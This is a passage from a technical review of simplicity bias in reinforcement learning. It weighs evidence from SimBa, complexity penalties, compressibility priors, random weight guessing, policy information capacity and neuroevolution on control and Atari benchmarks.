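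Adding residual connections to an MLP raised the average return by 50 points, adding layer normalisation raised it by 150, and the full combination raised it by 550, to about 700. Residual connections and layer normalisation also raised the simplicity score. On the three humanoid tasks, Lee and colleagues varied network size from 0.1 million to 17 million parameters. As the networks grew, returns fell for the MLP and rose for SimBa.

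They then compared score and return across twelve architectures with about 4.5 million parameters each: the MLP, SimBa, two rival designs and eight partial versions of SimBa. The correlation was 0.54 across all twelve and 0.79 among those with the running normalisation. With twelve points, a correlation of 0.54 has a 95% confidence interval from just below zero to about 0.85. The interval should be wider still, because most of the architectures share parts and so are not independent.

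More seriously, the same components could raise returns for reasons unrelated to simplicity. Normalisation keeps activations and gradients at a workable scale, which matters a great deal when the data keep changing. Lee and colleagues describe the final normalisation as a way to stabilise activations.

In one experiment by Lee and colleagues, removing the running normalisation from SimBa raised its simplicity score but greatly reduced its return. They suspect that the score is misleading here, because it is computed on inputs spread evenly over a grid, whereas running normalisation helps with uneven inputs. That is plausible, but it casts doubt on the other scores as well, because no agent in these tasks receives two evenly spread inputs.

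The evidence for the stability explanation is also mixed. Networks in reinforcement learning can gradually lose their ability to learn from new data, and signs of this include inactive neurons and very large activations. The MLP showed both signs and SimBa mostly did not. But when Lee and colleagues removed SimBa's components one at a time, returns fell while these signs hardly changed, so they don't explain what each component contributes. The simplicity score predicts the wrong direction of effect for one of the components.

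SimBa also kept improving when the agent made up to 16 weight updates per step of experience, a rate at which other agents tend to overfit their early data. Lee and colleagues credit the simplicity bias, but more stable training should produce the same result. Two tests would better separate these explanations, but Lee and colleagues run neither. One would change the score while leaving the normalisation alone, much as Mingard, Rees and colleagues changed the spread of the random weights in their classifiers. The other would measure the complexity of the trained networks.

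Making SimBa's critic larger generally raised returns, whereas making its actor larger tended to lower them. Lee and colleagues suggest that the actor may have a simpler function to learn. The critic's task is much closer to a classifier's because it learns to predict numbers, although its targets change during training. So whatever lets SimBa benefit from larger networks helps mainly in the critic, while people worry about the behaviour of the actor.

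### Penalising complex policies

A measure that works on trained networks and realistic inputs avoids some of these problems. In *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) gradually blend one input from the data, such as an image, into another. They record the network's output at several points along the way and fit a polynomial to those outputs. A polynomial of degree 1 is enough if the output changes in a straight line, while an output that rises and falls repeatedly needs a higher degree.

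The polynomial is a weighted sum of standard curves of degree 0, 1, 2 and so on, with weights c₀, c₁, c₂ and so on. The effective degree is

ED = Σ |c_k|·k

averaged over many pairs of inputs. A single path can mislead. For example, the product of two inputs has degree 2 but looks linear along any path on which one of the inputs stays constant. Zhang and colleagues prove that, for polynomials and reasonably spread-out data, a randomly chosen path has zero probability of hiding the true degree in this way.

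The effective degree is differentiable, so it can be used as a penalty in the training objective. Zhang and colleagues added this penalty to PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm that also trains an actor and a critic, and tested it on four games from Procgen, a benchmark that generates game levels automatically. The agents trained on 500 levels and then played levels they had never seen. The penalty applied only to the actor, because a critic may need to change its prediction abruptly, for example at the edge of a cliff.

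Averaged over three training runs per game, agents trained with the penalty reached higher final scores on unseen levels in Dodgeball, Fruitbot and StarPilot, and learned faster in Jumper. The experiment changes the policy's complexity directly without changing the architecture, so normalisation can't explain the result, though it might explain SimBa's.

But a policy can also lower the penalty without reacting more smoothly, by reacting less strongly to what it observes. This is because Zhang and colleagues used the version of the formula given above, which doubles if all the coefficients double, rather than their alternative, which divides by the total size of the coefficients. A policy that gives the same action probabilities for every observation has an effective degree of zero. Some of the gain may come from these weaker reactions.

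The experiment also tests whether simplicity helps, rather than whether training produces it. Zhang and colleagues report the Procgen agents' scores but not the effective degrees of the agents' policies. If the penalty worked by making policies simpler, this suggests that ordinary PPO had found policies more complex than was best for new levels. Any simplicity bias that the network and the algorithm already had was then too weak, or favoured a different kind of simplicity.

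Their classifier experiments include a case where favoring simplicity does not stop a network from learning an unintended cue. They joined each photograph of a car or truck to a handwritten 0 or 1 that always matched its class, so a network could tell the classes apart from either half. Networks trained with and without the penalty were both over 99.8% accurate, and both ignored the photographs almost entirely. When the experimenters scrambled the digits, accuracy fell to about 48%, roughly the level of guessing. Reading the digit was the simplest rule that fit the training data, whether or not the designer wanted the network to use it. An agent could likewise learn to follow an easy cue that happens to accompany reward in its training levels.

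### Repetition in successful behaviour

A walking robot repeats nearly the same leg movements at every stride. Saanum, Éltető and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning with Simple Sequence Priors*, argue that many control tasks have similarly repetitive solutions, so an agent can safely focus on compressible action sequences. They show that a simulated two-legged walker's actions became more compressible as it learned.

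This evidence is limited. Saanum and colleagues present the walker as an example of their own algorithm, which rewards compressibility, so it doesn't show what rewarding only walking would do. Agents also usually act less randomly as training goes on, which by itself makes their actions more compressible.

The more informative experiments changed the reward. All the agents build on SAC, which gives a bonus for acting randomly. In one version, LZ-SAC, each action also reduces the agent's reward according to how much that action lengthens the compressed record of its recent actions. The compressor is LZ4, a standard Lempel-Ziv program. In another version, SPAC, a small transformer learns to predict the agent's next action from its previous ones, and the agent gets more reward when the prediction is good.

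Saanum and colleagues trained each agent five times on eight tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite. LZ-SAC learned faster than ordinary SAC in most tasks and often ended with higher returns, and it did no worse in the others. SPAC did best on two tasks, swinging up a two-jointed pendulum and steering a fish. In the hopper, cheetah and walker tasks, however, its preference for simple behaviour held its return to only about 75% of LZ-SAC's. It learned to hold some joints at a constant setting and flip others between two extremes, and in one walking task it pushed itself along mostly with its left leg.

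LZ-SAC might have done better only because it acted less randomly, so Saanum and colleagues also tested ordinary SAC with a smaller bonus for randomness. SAC still did worse than LZ-SAC, and its returns often fell. This suggests that LZ-SAC did better partly because of its preference for repeated patterns.

In another test, the trained policy chose the first 15 actions of an episode, after which the agent received no more observations. A generator then continued the sequence by favouring actions that LZ4 could encode in few bytes. In the cheetah and walker tasks, this scored clearly better than random actions and nearly as well as the trained transformer. LZ4 contains no information about either task, so rewarding behaviour in them must be highly repetitive.

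But these are mostly tasks about moving a body, where repetition is expected, and compressible actions don't imply a simple policy. A simple policy can also produce incompressible actions. Suppose a door opens only when the agent enters a random 1,000-digit code written on the wall next to it. The policy "enter each digit as you read it" is very short, but the resulting actions are almost incompressible, so LZ-SAC would penalize the agent for entering the code.

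### Is there a reason to prefer simple policies?

A network may favour simple policies whether or not there is a good reason to. For predictions, there is a standard argument for favouring simple hypotheses. The probabilities of all the competing hypotheses must add up to 1, and we can write down infinitely many hypotheses. A forecaster therefore can't give them all the same probability, and must give very little to any hypothesis beyond a certain length.

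Expected return has no such limit, because discovering that one policy is better than expected doesn't make any other policy worse. A policy stored as an enormous table has the same expected return as a short rule that chooses the same actions, so an ideal agent that knows every policy's expected return has no reason to prefer the simpler one.

Common practice partly reflects this difference. Supervised learning often penalises large weights to get simpler predictors. PPO and SAC usually reward randomness in the policy instead, which encourages varied behaviour but not a simple internal rule. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for board games, penalises large weights, but its network is trained much as in supervised learning, to predict the winner of a game and the moves that a search will rank highest.

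One possible reason for simplicity is that real agents estimate expected returns from a limited number of episodes, so the policy that looks best may only have been lucky. Suppose 1,000 policies are equally good and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1 point. The best-looking policy will appear to be about 3.2 points better than it is. With a million policies, the figure is about 4.9 points. Restricting the search to fewer policies reduces this error, just as it reduces overfitting in prediction.

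However, this argument supports searching any small set of policies, whether or not they are simple. A list of 1,000 complicated policies, fixed in advance, would limit the error equally well. Favouring simple policies also requires believing that good policies are more common among them, which depends on the task. The error also shrinks with more data, falling from 3.2 points to about 0.03 if each estimate averages 10,000 independent episodes. An agent with only 500 training levels, like those in the Procgen experiment, therefore has much more to gain from a restricted search than one that can generate new levels indefinitely.

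One can also derive simple policies from simple beliefs. In posterior sampling, an agent keeps a probability distribution over possible environments, draws one environment M from it and follows the best policy for M until it draws again. If the distribution favours simple environments, the policy will tend to be simple too, because

K(π*) ≤ K(M) + constant

Here π* is an optimal policy for M, and the description of M includes its rewards. The proof is a program that contains that description and an instruction to find an optimal policy for M.

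The program may take far too long to run. The rules of chess fit on a few pages, so perfect play has a short description, but nobody can compute it. If the agent uses a practical planning method h instead, the bound becomes K(M) + K(h), plus a constant, and a good h may be long. A network that must choose a move in a fraction of a second may need to store much of the knowledge that the short program would work out from the rules. In this account, the preference for simplicity also applies to the agent's beliefs about the world and carries over to the policy through them. The actor in PPO or SAC isn't computed from an explicit hypothesis about the environment, so the preference doesn't automatically carry over to it.

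Planning as inference makes the connection closer by treating actions as something to predict. The agent starts with a probability distribution over its own future actions, conditions it on a good outcome, and acts on the result. If the starting distribution favours simple action sequences, the agent will too, so its preference for simple behaviour is a special case of the preference for simple hypotheses.

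In a simple version of this scheme, the probability of an action sequence a is proportional to φ(a)·exp(R(a)/α), where φ is the starting distribution, R is the return and α sets the weight given to the starting distribution. The agents of Saanum and colleagues balance return against simplicity in a similar way, usually with α = 0.1. If one sequence is 20 bits simpler than another and φ halves with each extra bit, the simpler one starts out about a million times more probable. With α = 0.1, the more complex sequence needs a return about 1.4 points higher to become equally probable.

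This specifies how much reward to trade for simplicity but gives no reason to make the trade. If the agent already knows that the complex sequence earns one point more, choosing the simpler one just loses a point. The budget argument applies to φ because φ is a probability distribution, but an agent that knows the returns doesn't have to use such a distribution. As α approaches zero, the preference for simplicity remains only among sequences with equal returns.

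## How often randomly drawn weights give a good policy

Researchers can use random weight guessing to see which policies a network tends to produce without the influence of a training algorithm. They draw a full set of weights at random, let the network control the agent for a few episodes, record the return, and start again with fresh weights. Unlike evolution strategies and other step-by-step searches, this method never uses earlier results to choose the next guess. The solution density is the share of draws that reach a chosen score. It depends on the task, the network, the distribution of weights and the chosen score.

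Guessing is also the brute-force training procedure from the classifier argument, so the successful draws follow the prior, apart from some luck in the episodes. This does not establish whether the successful policies are simple.

If k of N draws succeed, the estimated density p is k/N, and the first success takes 1/p draws on average. Low densities are hard to measure. With one success in 10,000 draws, the 95% confidence interval for the true density runs from about 1 in 400,000 to 1 in 1,800. With no successes in 10,000 draws, we can conclude only that the density is probably below 3 in 10,000.

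### Five small control tasks

*Analyzing Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks with Random Weight Guessing* (Oller, Glasmachers and Cuccu, 2020) tests randomly drawn weights on five tasks from OpenAI Gym, a standard collection of test environments. In CartPole, the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. In Acrobot, it swings a two-jointed arm above a line, and in Pendulum, it swings a rod up and tries to keep it there. In MountainCar, a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. MountainCarContinuous is the same problem with an adjustable engine force.

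The networks had tanh units and zero, one or two hidden layers of four units each, for a total of 2 to 52 weights. For each network and task, Oller and colleagues drew 10,000 weight vectors from a standard normal distribution and ran 20 episodes with each. They took the scores that count as "solved" from public leaderboards. They report the share of successful draws only for CartPole, but the best scores and 99.9th percentiles give bounds for the other tasks.

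| Task | Score that counts as solved | Best average score with 0, 1 and 2 hidden layers | Draws that solved the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 195 | 200, 200, 200 | Over 3% with no hidden layer |
| MountainCarContinuous | 90 | 0, 44.0, 96.1 | Between 1 and about 10 in 10,000 with two hidden layers, otherwise none |
| MountainCar | −110 | −120.2, −137.7, −123.3 | None |
| Acrobot | −60 | −75.6, −77.3, −76.0 | None |
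| Pendulum | −140 | −811.6, −870.4, −635.3 | None |

Oller and colleagues conclude that CartPole is trivial and probably unsuitable for testing sophisticated algorithms. They also list MountainCar among the tasks that simple networks can solve, although the best network they drew fell short of their own threshold.

The fraction of random draws that succeed depends heavily on what counts as success. CartPole episodes end after 200 steps, so a policy that would drop the pole at step 201 gets the same top score as one that could balance it for hours. A blog post, *simple algoritms for solving cartpole*, describes guessing four weights between −1 and 1 until the pole stayed up for one full episode. This took 13.53 draws on average, which implies a success rate of about 7%. The 3% figure is based on a stricter test, a high average over 20 episodes, which probably explains most of the difference.

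Some of the zeros in the table are also due more to the threshold than to the task. In *Policy Information Capacity*, Furuta, Matsushima and colleagues (2021) trained agents on the same five tasks, using 23 combinations of algorithm and settings for each. On Acrobot, none of these agents reached the threshold of −60 either. The best averaged −64.8 and the average across all 23 was −163, while about ten in 10,000 guessed networks without a hidden layer scored −80.5 or better. On Pendulum, guessing did fail, since the best guess scored −635 while the best trained agents averaged −129.

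In MountainCarContinuous, 16 of the 23 trained combinations averaged a score of zero, which is what a car gets if it hardly uses its engine. The best of 10,000 random guesses matched the best trained agent. A low solution density therefore doesn't mean training will do better than guessing, although the best guess had the advantage of being picked for its score.

### Benchmarks that guessing solved

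Long before this, researchers had used guessing to identify easy benchmarks. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1996), in *LSTM can Solve Hard Long Time Lag Problems*, reported that random guessing solved several published test problems faster than the algorithms those problems were supposed to promote. Schmidhuber, Hochreiter and Bengio (1999) gave the details in *Evaluating Benchmark Problems by Random Guessing*. The problems involved sequence classification rather than control, and the networks were recurrent, meaning they have a memory because they feed some of their activity back into themselves.

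Schmidhuber and colleagues repeatedly drew all weights uniformly between −100 and 100 until a network classified 100 training sequences correctly, each 500 to 600 steps long. In the easiest problem, a single unit had to store one bit from the start of the sequence. Guessing solved it in 6 tries on average, compared with 1,600 trials for several earlier methods. For parity, the task of deciding whether a sequence contains an odd number of 1s, a network with one hidden unit took 2,906 guesses on average. In every experiment, the guessed networks also classified at least 99% of new test sequences correctly.

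Schmidhuber and colleagues attribute these successes to solutions being dense in weight space, and they argue that such problems are not convincing benchmarks. They don't recommend guessing as a learning method, because realistic tasks need too many weights or too much precision. Small changes to a task made guessing much slower. Adding noise to the parity inputs raised the average from 2,906 guesses to 41,400. When the class of a sequence depended on its first three elements instead of only the first, the average rose from about 1,000 to 68,000.

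Schmidhuber and colleagues also point out that successful guesses typically land in flat minima, regions where small changes to the weights hardly affect the error. These regions are large, so random draws often land in them. The weights there need little precision, which is a kind of simplicity in the weights rather than in the function they compute. For guesses that favour short, fast programs, they refer to a separate method that builds the preference for simplicity into how it draws the weights.

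### Policy information capacity

Solution density reduces the whole distribution of returns to one number. Furuta and colleagues instead measure how much a policy's weights reveal about its return. Their policy information capacity (PIC) is the mutual information between the two:

PIC = H(R) − E[H(R | θ)]

Here H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, R is the return of an episode and E is the average over random weights θ. If half of all weight vectors always earn 100 points and the other half always earn 0, knowing the weights is enough to predict the return exactly. This removes one bit of uncertainty, so the PIC is 1 bit. If instead every policy earns 0 or 100 with equal probability in each episode, returns vary just as much overall, but knowing the weights doesn't help predict them, so the PIC is zero.

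A second version, policy-optimal information capacity (POIC), replaces the return with a yes-or-no variable for whether the episode was optimal. An episode with return r counts as optimal with probability exp((r − r_max)/η), where r_max is the highest possible return and η sets how quickly the probability falls as r drops below r_max. Furuta and colleagues choose the η that makes the POIC largest.

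They estimated both measures for 13 tasks, including simulated walkers and a humanoid. For each task they used 56 combinations of network and weight distribution, 1,000 weight vectors per combination and 1,000 episodes per vector. They measured how easy each task is by the average normalised score of many trained agents. This score had a correlation of 0.81 with POIC, −0.30 with PIC, and only 0.14 with the average return of the random policies, normalised in the same way. The average return of random policies is thus a poor guide to how well training will do. POIC may predict this better because it gives most weight to the highest returns.

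Neither measure can replace solution density, because a low value can mean that a task is either nearly impossible or trivial. If one weight vector in 10,000 always succeeds and the rest always fail, the PIC is about 0.0015 bits, and it is the same if those proportions are reversed. POIC also falls to zero if every policy is optimal.

All of these experiments use small simulated control tasks or short sequence problems. More recent guessing experiments draw weights from a very different distribution, close to the weights of a pretrained language model.

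### Weight scale and architecture

The scale of the weights does not matter for a CartPole network without a hidden layer, because the network picks the action with the higher output and doubling every weight doesn't change which output is higher. With hidden layers, small weights keep tanh units in their nearly linear range, and large weights push their outputs close to −1 or 1. Oller and colleagues found no need to tune the scale for their tiny networks, and the choice between a uniform and a normal distribution made almost no difference.

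In other cases the density depends heavily on the range from which the weights are drawn. A tanh unit can store a bit for 500 steps only if its connection to itself has a weight above 1, because with a smaller weight its activity fades towards zero. If Schmidhuber and colleagues had drawn weights between −1 and 1 instead of −100 and 100, the density for their easiest problem would have dropped from about one in six to practically zero.

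Furuta and colleagues found that larger random weights can raise or lower POIC, depending on the task. They tested a network with two hidden layers of 64 units, using either standard normal weights or Xavier initialisation, a common method that draws smaller weights for wider layers. The larger standard normal weights gave a POIC about 15 times higher in MountainCarContinuous and about 8 times lower in HalfCheetah, a running task. In CartPole the two values were similar.

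They also checked whether networks with a higher POIC did better after training with PPO. For each of the 32 combinations of eight tasks and four weight distributions, they calculated the correlation across seven networks. Five correlations were significantly positive and two were significantly negative, so a network that does well with random weights does not reliably do better after training.

Architecture matters even when the scale is fixed. Removing one type of connection from a recurrent network reduced the average number of guesses needed to solve parity from 2,797 to 250. Oller and colleagues found, to their surprise, that good policies were generally more common without bias terms, the constants that a network can add to each unit's input. In MountainCar, fewer than about ten in 10,000 networks with bias terms ever reached the goal, while at least ten in 10,000 without them reached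 it fast enough to average a score of about −149 or better. *Weight Agnostic Neural Networks* describes a search for architectures that can perform a task when all their connections share one random weight.

Symmetry is a likely reason for the effect in CartPole. In a tanh network without bias terms, reversing the sign of every observation reverses the sign of every output. A network that pushes left when the pole leans left must therefore push right in the mirror-image situation, as balancing requires. Such a network cannot compute "always push left", perhaps the simplest policy there is. Removing the simplest policies can evidently make good ones more common, so a high density of good policies may reflect a good fit between network and task rather than a preference for simplicity.

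### Common does not mean simple

If one draw in 10,000 succeeds, the improbability of success is log₂(10,000), or about 13.3 bits, which is about as unlikely as 13 coin flips all landing heads. On this scale, CartPole is at most about 5 bits, and a task with no success in 10,000 draws is probably more than 11.7 bits.

The density is the combined probability of all the policies that succeed, and there may be an enormous number of them, so the coding-theorem bound does not show that a successful policy has a complexity of at most about 13 bits. That conclusion would follow, up to the constants in the bound, if every successful draw computed the same policy.

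Suppose the seven-sensor agent only ever encounters 13 of its 128 combinations of readings, and has to press the right button for each. If a fair coin flip decides the button for each of the 128 combinations, the prior has no simplicity bias, and the chance of success is 2^(−13), or 1 in 8,192. There are 2^115 successful policies, all equally probable, and nearly all have a complexity above 100 bits. The 13 bits measure how much of the policy the task fixes, and the other 115 choices can be arbitrarily complicated.

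A high density of successful weight vectors normally implies that at least one successful policy has a short description. If about one draw in 10,000 succeeds, a program can run a fixed pseudorandom generator and use a successful vector at roughly the 10,000th position. Writing down that position takes about 13 bits, and describing the generator and network adds a constant. But the typical successful draw can be far more complex.

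The parity experiment is better evidence of a preference for simplicity, because success there determines much more of the function the network computes. Random guesses at the labels would get all 100 training sequences right with probability of about 2^(−100). The best recurrent network did so once in 250 draws, or about 2^(−8), and then classified new sequences correctly. Its prior clearly gives this short rule far more probability than a uniform prior would. However, Schmidhuber and colleagues tested only short rules, so there is no complex rule for comparison.

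For a control task, one would need to record each successful network's actions on a fixed grid of observations, estimate the complexity of that list of actions, and plot it against how often the list recurs. One would also need to compare the successful draws with the failed ones. If the prior favours simple policies in general, the successful ones will tend to be simple too, and only this comparison would show whether they are simpler or more complex than usual.

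CartPole is small enough for this test. With three values for each of the four observations, the grid has 81 points, and a network without a hidden layer can assign actions to them in at most about 171,000 different ways. Many of these would recur in a million draws. Oller and colleagues needed about 190 seconds for 10,000 draws on a 32-core machine, so a million would take a little over five hours. Networks with hidden layers would be more informative, because their policies can differ more in complexity, but they would need larger samples. Neither Oller and colleagues nor Furuta and colleagues ran this test, because they recorded the returns of their random policies but not their complexity.

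## Random search, neuroevolution and weight-agnostic networks

Random weight guessing also works on some problems that look much harder than CartPole. *Deep Neuroevolution* (Such, Madhavan and colleagues, 2017) tested it on Atari games, using a network of more than four million weights that turns the pixels of recent frames into joystick moves. The paper used guessing as a control for its main subject, a genetic algorithm that improves a population of networks by copying the best ones with small random changes.

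Genetic algorithms belong to neuroevolution, which trains neural networks by random variation and selection. Because they search step by step, they can reach a tiny region of good policies as long as returns improve along the way. Their success therefore doesn't show that good policies fill a large part of weight space. Sampling weights independently at random does measure how much of the space good policies fill.

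### Guessing four million weights

For each game, Such and colleagues sampled networks from the initialisation distribution until they had played about a billion frames in total, and reported the best network's score. That is enough for roughly 100,000 episodes, judging by the genetic algorithm's runs, which had the same budget. They compared these scores with published ones for three leading algorithms of the time. DQN learns to predict the return that follows each action, A3C trains an actor and a critic, and evolution strategies move a single network towards random variants that score well.

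Out of 13 games, guessing beat DQN on three, evolution strategies on three and A3C on six. These are the seven games on which it beat at least one of them:

| Game | Guessing | DQN | A3C | Evolution strategies | Genetic algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amidar | 143 | 978 | 264 | 112 | 263 |
| Enduro | 36 | 729 | −82 | 95 | 60 |
| Frostbite | 1,164 | 797 | 191 | 370 | 4,536 |
| Gravitar | 431 | 473 | 304 | 805 | 476 |
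| Kangaroo | 1,099 | 7,259 | 94 | 11,200 | 3,790 |
| Skiing | −7,679 | −13,062 | −10,911 | −15,443 | −6,502 |
| Venture | 488 | 163 | 23 | 760 | 969 |

The genetic algorithm's first generation consists of 1,000 randomly drawn networks, so it gives a rough estimate of solution density. In the median of five runs, the best of these networks outscored the fully trained DQN on Skiing and Venture, and A3C on five games. If the best of 1,000 draws beats a given score about half the time, then about one draw in 1,400 beats it, which is an improbability of only about 10 bits in a space with four million dimensions.

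However, the choice of games favors random search. Such and colleagues picked nine of the 13 because evolution strategies did especially well or especially badly on them. They took the other four, Assault, Asterix, Asteroids and Atlantis, from the start of an alphabetical list, and random search lost to all three algorithms on those. The comparison is also uneven, since DQN trained on a fifth as many frames and A3C's scores come from different starting positions. A3C scored only 23 points on Venture, so random search's win there mostly reflects A3C's poor performance.

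One guessed network scored 3,620 in Frostbite, where the player jumps between moving rows of icebergs to build an igloo and earns a large reward for entering it. The network built the igloo with a series of 17 actions, went straight in, and then did the same on a harder level. Its median score over 200 varied starts was 3,170, so its success didn't depend on one lucky start. It was an unusually good find, though, as the best network from the median run scored 1,164.

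If a third of the available actions would have worked at each of those 17 steps, an agent choosing actions at random would complete the series about once in 130 million attempts, far more than the control could make. A network with random weights behaves more regularly, because it always takes the same action on the same screen and often takes similar actions on similar screens. Such and colleagues suggest that this regularity helps exploration in methods that vary the weights. One would also expect it from a prior that favours simple policies, but they did not measure the complexity of their networks.

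Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, found that the same tendency hindered learning. In some Atari games, their randomly perturbed networks tended to choose one action whatever was on the screen, which is about as simple as a policy can be. They fixed this with virtual batch normalisation, which rescales activations using a fixed set of reference frames and makes an untrained network more sensitive to small changes in the image. As with the bias terms in CartPole, learning improved once the simplest policies became less common. The observation is informal, and they did not report how often constant policies occurred, but the policy networks were a realistic size for the time.

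### Two step-by-step searches

In each generation of the genetic algorithm, 1,000 networks play the game and the best 20 become parents. Each new network is a copy of a randomly chosen parent with noise added to every weight:

θ′ = θ + σε

Here ε is a vector of standard normal random numbers and σ is 0.002. The best network also survives unchanged. With a billion frames per game, the genetic algorithm did about as well as the other methods and got the top score on three of the 13 games. It beat guessing on all 13, and the margin was statistically significant on nine. But it took about 15 times as long as evolution strategies to make a simulated humanoid walk, and did slightly worse.

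Evolution strategies keep only one network. At each step, the algorithm makes n noisy copies of it, lets each play an episode, and moves the weights towards the copies with high returns:

θ_new = θ + (α/(nσ)) Σ F_i ε_i

F_i is the return of copy i, ε_i is the noise added to it, and α sets the step size. On average, this step follows the gradient of the noisy copies' mean return, without calculating a gradient through the network. Salimans and colleagues tested the method on 51 Atari games and beat A3C's published scores on 23 of them. On simulated robots, it matched TRPO, a forerunner of PPO, using 0.3 to 8 times as much experience.

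Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, reimplemented the method on eight Atari games and got roughly the original scores. They also tried a version from the 1970s, which moves to a weighted average of the 50 best copies out of 798. The older version did significantly better in 9 of 24 comparisons and significantly worse in 7. Both versions often got stuck at mediocre scores for long periods. On Qbert, three runs of the older version averaged about 5,100, 16,700 and 263,000 points, the last by exploiting a bug in the game. The solution density was the same in all three runs, so the differences must come from the path each search took.

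### Density and searchability

A task with 100 on-off switches that must all be in the right position shows the difference between the two kinds of evidence. Random guessing finds the right setting about once in 2^100, or roughly 10^30, draws. If the score is the number of correct switches, flipping each switch in turn and keeping the flips that help finds it in 100 flips. The right setting is equally rare in both cases. If the score depends only on whether all 100 switches are right, flipping them one at a time is no better than guessing.

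In this example, each added switch halves the density but adds only one step to the search. Evolution strategies scale similarly. Salimans and colleagues cite an analysis in which the number of steps grows in proportion to the number of weights, and they argue that even this can be too pessimistic. For instance, giving a linear model two copies of every input doubles the number of weights but does not make the problem harder.

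Such and colleagues conclude that ever better solutions are unexpectedly dense. Their random-search control supports this for the first step, since some random draws are quite good networks. For later steps, the genetic algorithm's results show only that better networks are common near good ones. If each of 50 generations finds an improvement that one neighbour in 1,000 has, the chance of finding all 50 with one try at each is 10^(−150). The final policy could be about that rare among random draws, in which case random search would almost certainly never find it.

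They store each network as a list of 28-bit seeds, one per generation. The random numbers come from a fixed table, so the list is enough to rebuild all four million weights, though it takes up only a few thousand bytes. This limits the complexity of every evolved network. The limit applies equally to networks that failed, so it is not evidence that selection favoured simple policies.

A search can also fail even when solutions are within its reach. Such and colleagues built a maze in which a robot's reward depends on its straight-line distance from the goal, so heading for the goal leads it into a dead end. The genetic algorithm, evolution strategies, DQN and a relative of A3C all failed. Such and colleagues then ran the genetic algorithm again, but rewarded networks for ending up in places that earlier ones had not reached. This version found the goal, with the same network, initial weights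 and density of solutions.

In *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution*, Nisioti, Cossu and colleagues (2026) trained agents on tasks that changed during training. Evolution strategies gave the best balance between learning new tasks and remembering old ones in 8 of 18 settings, and no conventional reinforcement-learning method was clearly best in any. But when the researchers reversed the order of the actions in Acrobot and MountainCar, evolution strategies learned only one of the two orders. After the switch, nearly all the noisy copies of the policy earned the same return, so the algorithm had no gradient to follow.

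### Wide and narrow solutions

A successful search gives little information about the total volume of good weights, but researchers can measure the volume around the solution it finds. Nisioti and colleagues add random noise to a trained policy's weights and increase it until half of the altered policies no longer solve the task. They call the noise level at that point, measured as a fraction of the size of each layer's weights, the neighbourhood width.

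Evolution strategies found the widest neighbourhoods, while PPO's was very small in the example the paper maps. One reason is that evolution strategies maximise the average return of noisy copies of a policy. Suppose a tenth of the copies around a narrow peak earn 1,000 points and the rest earn nothing. Their average is 100, so a broad plateau where every copy earns 200 scores higher. This bias towards regions of large volume comes from the optimiser and would exist even if the initialisation distribution had no simplicity bias.

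These widths are a problem for any general claim that training amounts to sampling from the prior. If methods settle in regions of clearly different width on the same task, they cannot all be drawing weights from the same posterior. They might still find similar functions, because neighbourhood width, like the flatness of a minimum, depends on the weights and can differ between networks that compute the same function.

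Other recent work also treats neuroevolution as a competitor to reinforcement learning rather than as a probe of weight space. *When Does Neuroevolution Outcompete Reinforcement Learning in Transfer Learning Tasks?* (2025) compares the two on curricula of related tasks. Nisioti and colleagues report that reinforcement learning often collapsed when the task changed, while neuroevolution got further. *Playing Atari Space Invaders with Sparse Cosine Optimized Policy Evolution* (2025) compresses the game's inputs before evolving a policy, because evolution strategies struggle with high-dimensional inputs. Researchers now also apply evolution strategies to language models, starting from pretrained weights.

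### Linear policies that walk

*Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning* (Mania, Guy and Recht, 2018) uses "random search" to mean a step-by-step search in random directions. Its method, augmented random search, starts with every weight at zero and never draws a policy from an initialisation distribution, so its success cannot show that good policies are common under such a distribution.

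The policy has no hidden layer. It multiplies the observation by a matrix M to get the action, after a running normalisation like SimBa's. At each step, the algorithm draws N random matrices δ_k and runs two episodes for each, one with M + νδ_k and one with M − νδ_k, where ν sets the size of the change. It ranks the directions by the better of their two returns, keeps the top b, and updates

M_new = M + (α/(bσ_R)) Σ (r_k⁺ − r_k⁻) δ_k

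The sum runs over the b directions kept, r_k⁺ and r_k⁻ are the two returns for direction k, and σ_R is the standard deviation of the 2b returns. Dividing by σ_R stops the steps from growing as returns become more variable during training.

Mania and colleagues tested this on six simulated bodies that have to swim, hop, run or walk. Their linear policies needed about 2,000 episodes to reach a set return on the hopper and 20,800 on the four-legged "ant", compared with 10,000 and 73,500 for neural networks trained with TRPO. TRPO needed fewer episodes on the two-legged walker. The humanoid's linear policy has 6,392 weights, connecting 376 inputs to 17 outputs. The best one averaged a return of 11,600, which Mania and colleagues describe as the highest in the literature at the time. Training succeeded for about 70% of 100 random seeds on every task except the walker, where the rate was 20%.

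To reach those returns, Mania and colleagues had to remove a bonus that several of the tasks give for every step without a fall. They restored it for evaluation. When the bonus was included in training, the search tended to find policies that stand still for all 1,000 steps, which earns the humanoid nearly 5,000 points. The search settled on standing still because it scored well and the policies nearby fell over. Although standing still is a simple behaviour, one would not need a simplicity bias to explain this result.

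The success of linear policies is better evidence about the tasks than about weight space, because it shows that a restricted class of functions contains good solutions. For the seven-sensor agent, a network without a hidden layer can compute about 8.4 billion of the 2^128 possible policies, so specifying one takes about 33 bits instead of 128. The saving is harder to calculate for the humanoid, because the linear policy's 6,392 weights would not have a short description if they were arbitrary, and it is unclear how precise they need to be.

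Mania and colleagues overstate slightly when they call linear policies perfectly adequate for these tasks. After ten million steps on HalfCheetah, their method averaged about 5,000 points, compared with about 11,500 for neural networks trained with SAC. Either linear policies cannot match that score or the search failed to find one that does. Where a good linear policy does exist, a larger network trained on reward will not necessarily find it. On the humanoid, different seeds produced policies that hopped on one leg, walked backwards or moved in a swirling motion, so even the linear class contains several kinds of solution.

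### One weight for every connection

In *Weight Agnostic Neural Networks*, Adam Gaier and David Ha searched for network architectures that work when every connection has the same weight, whatever that weight is.

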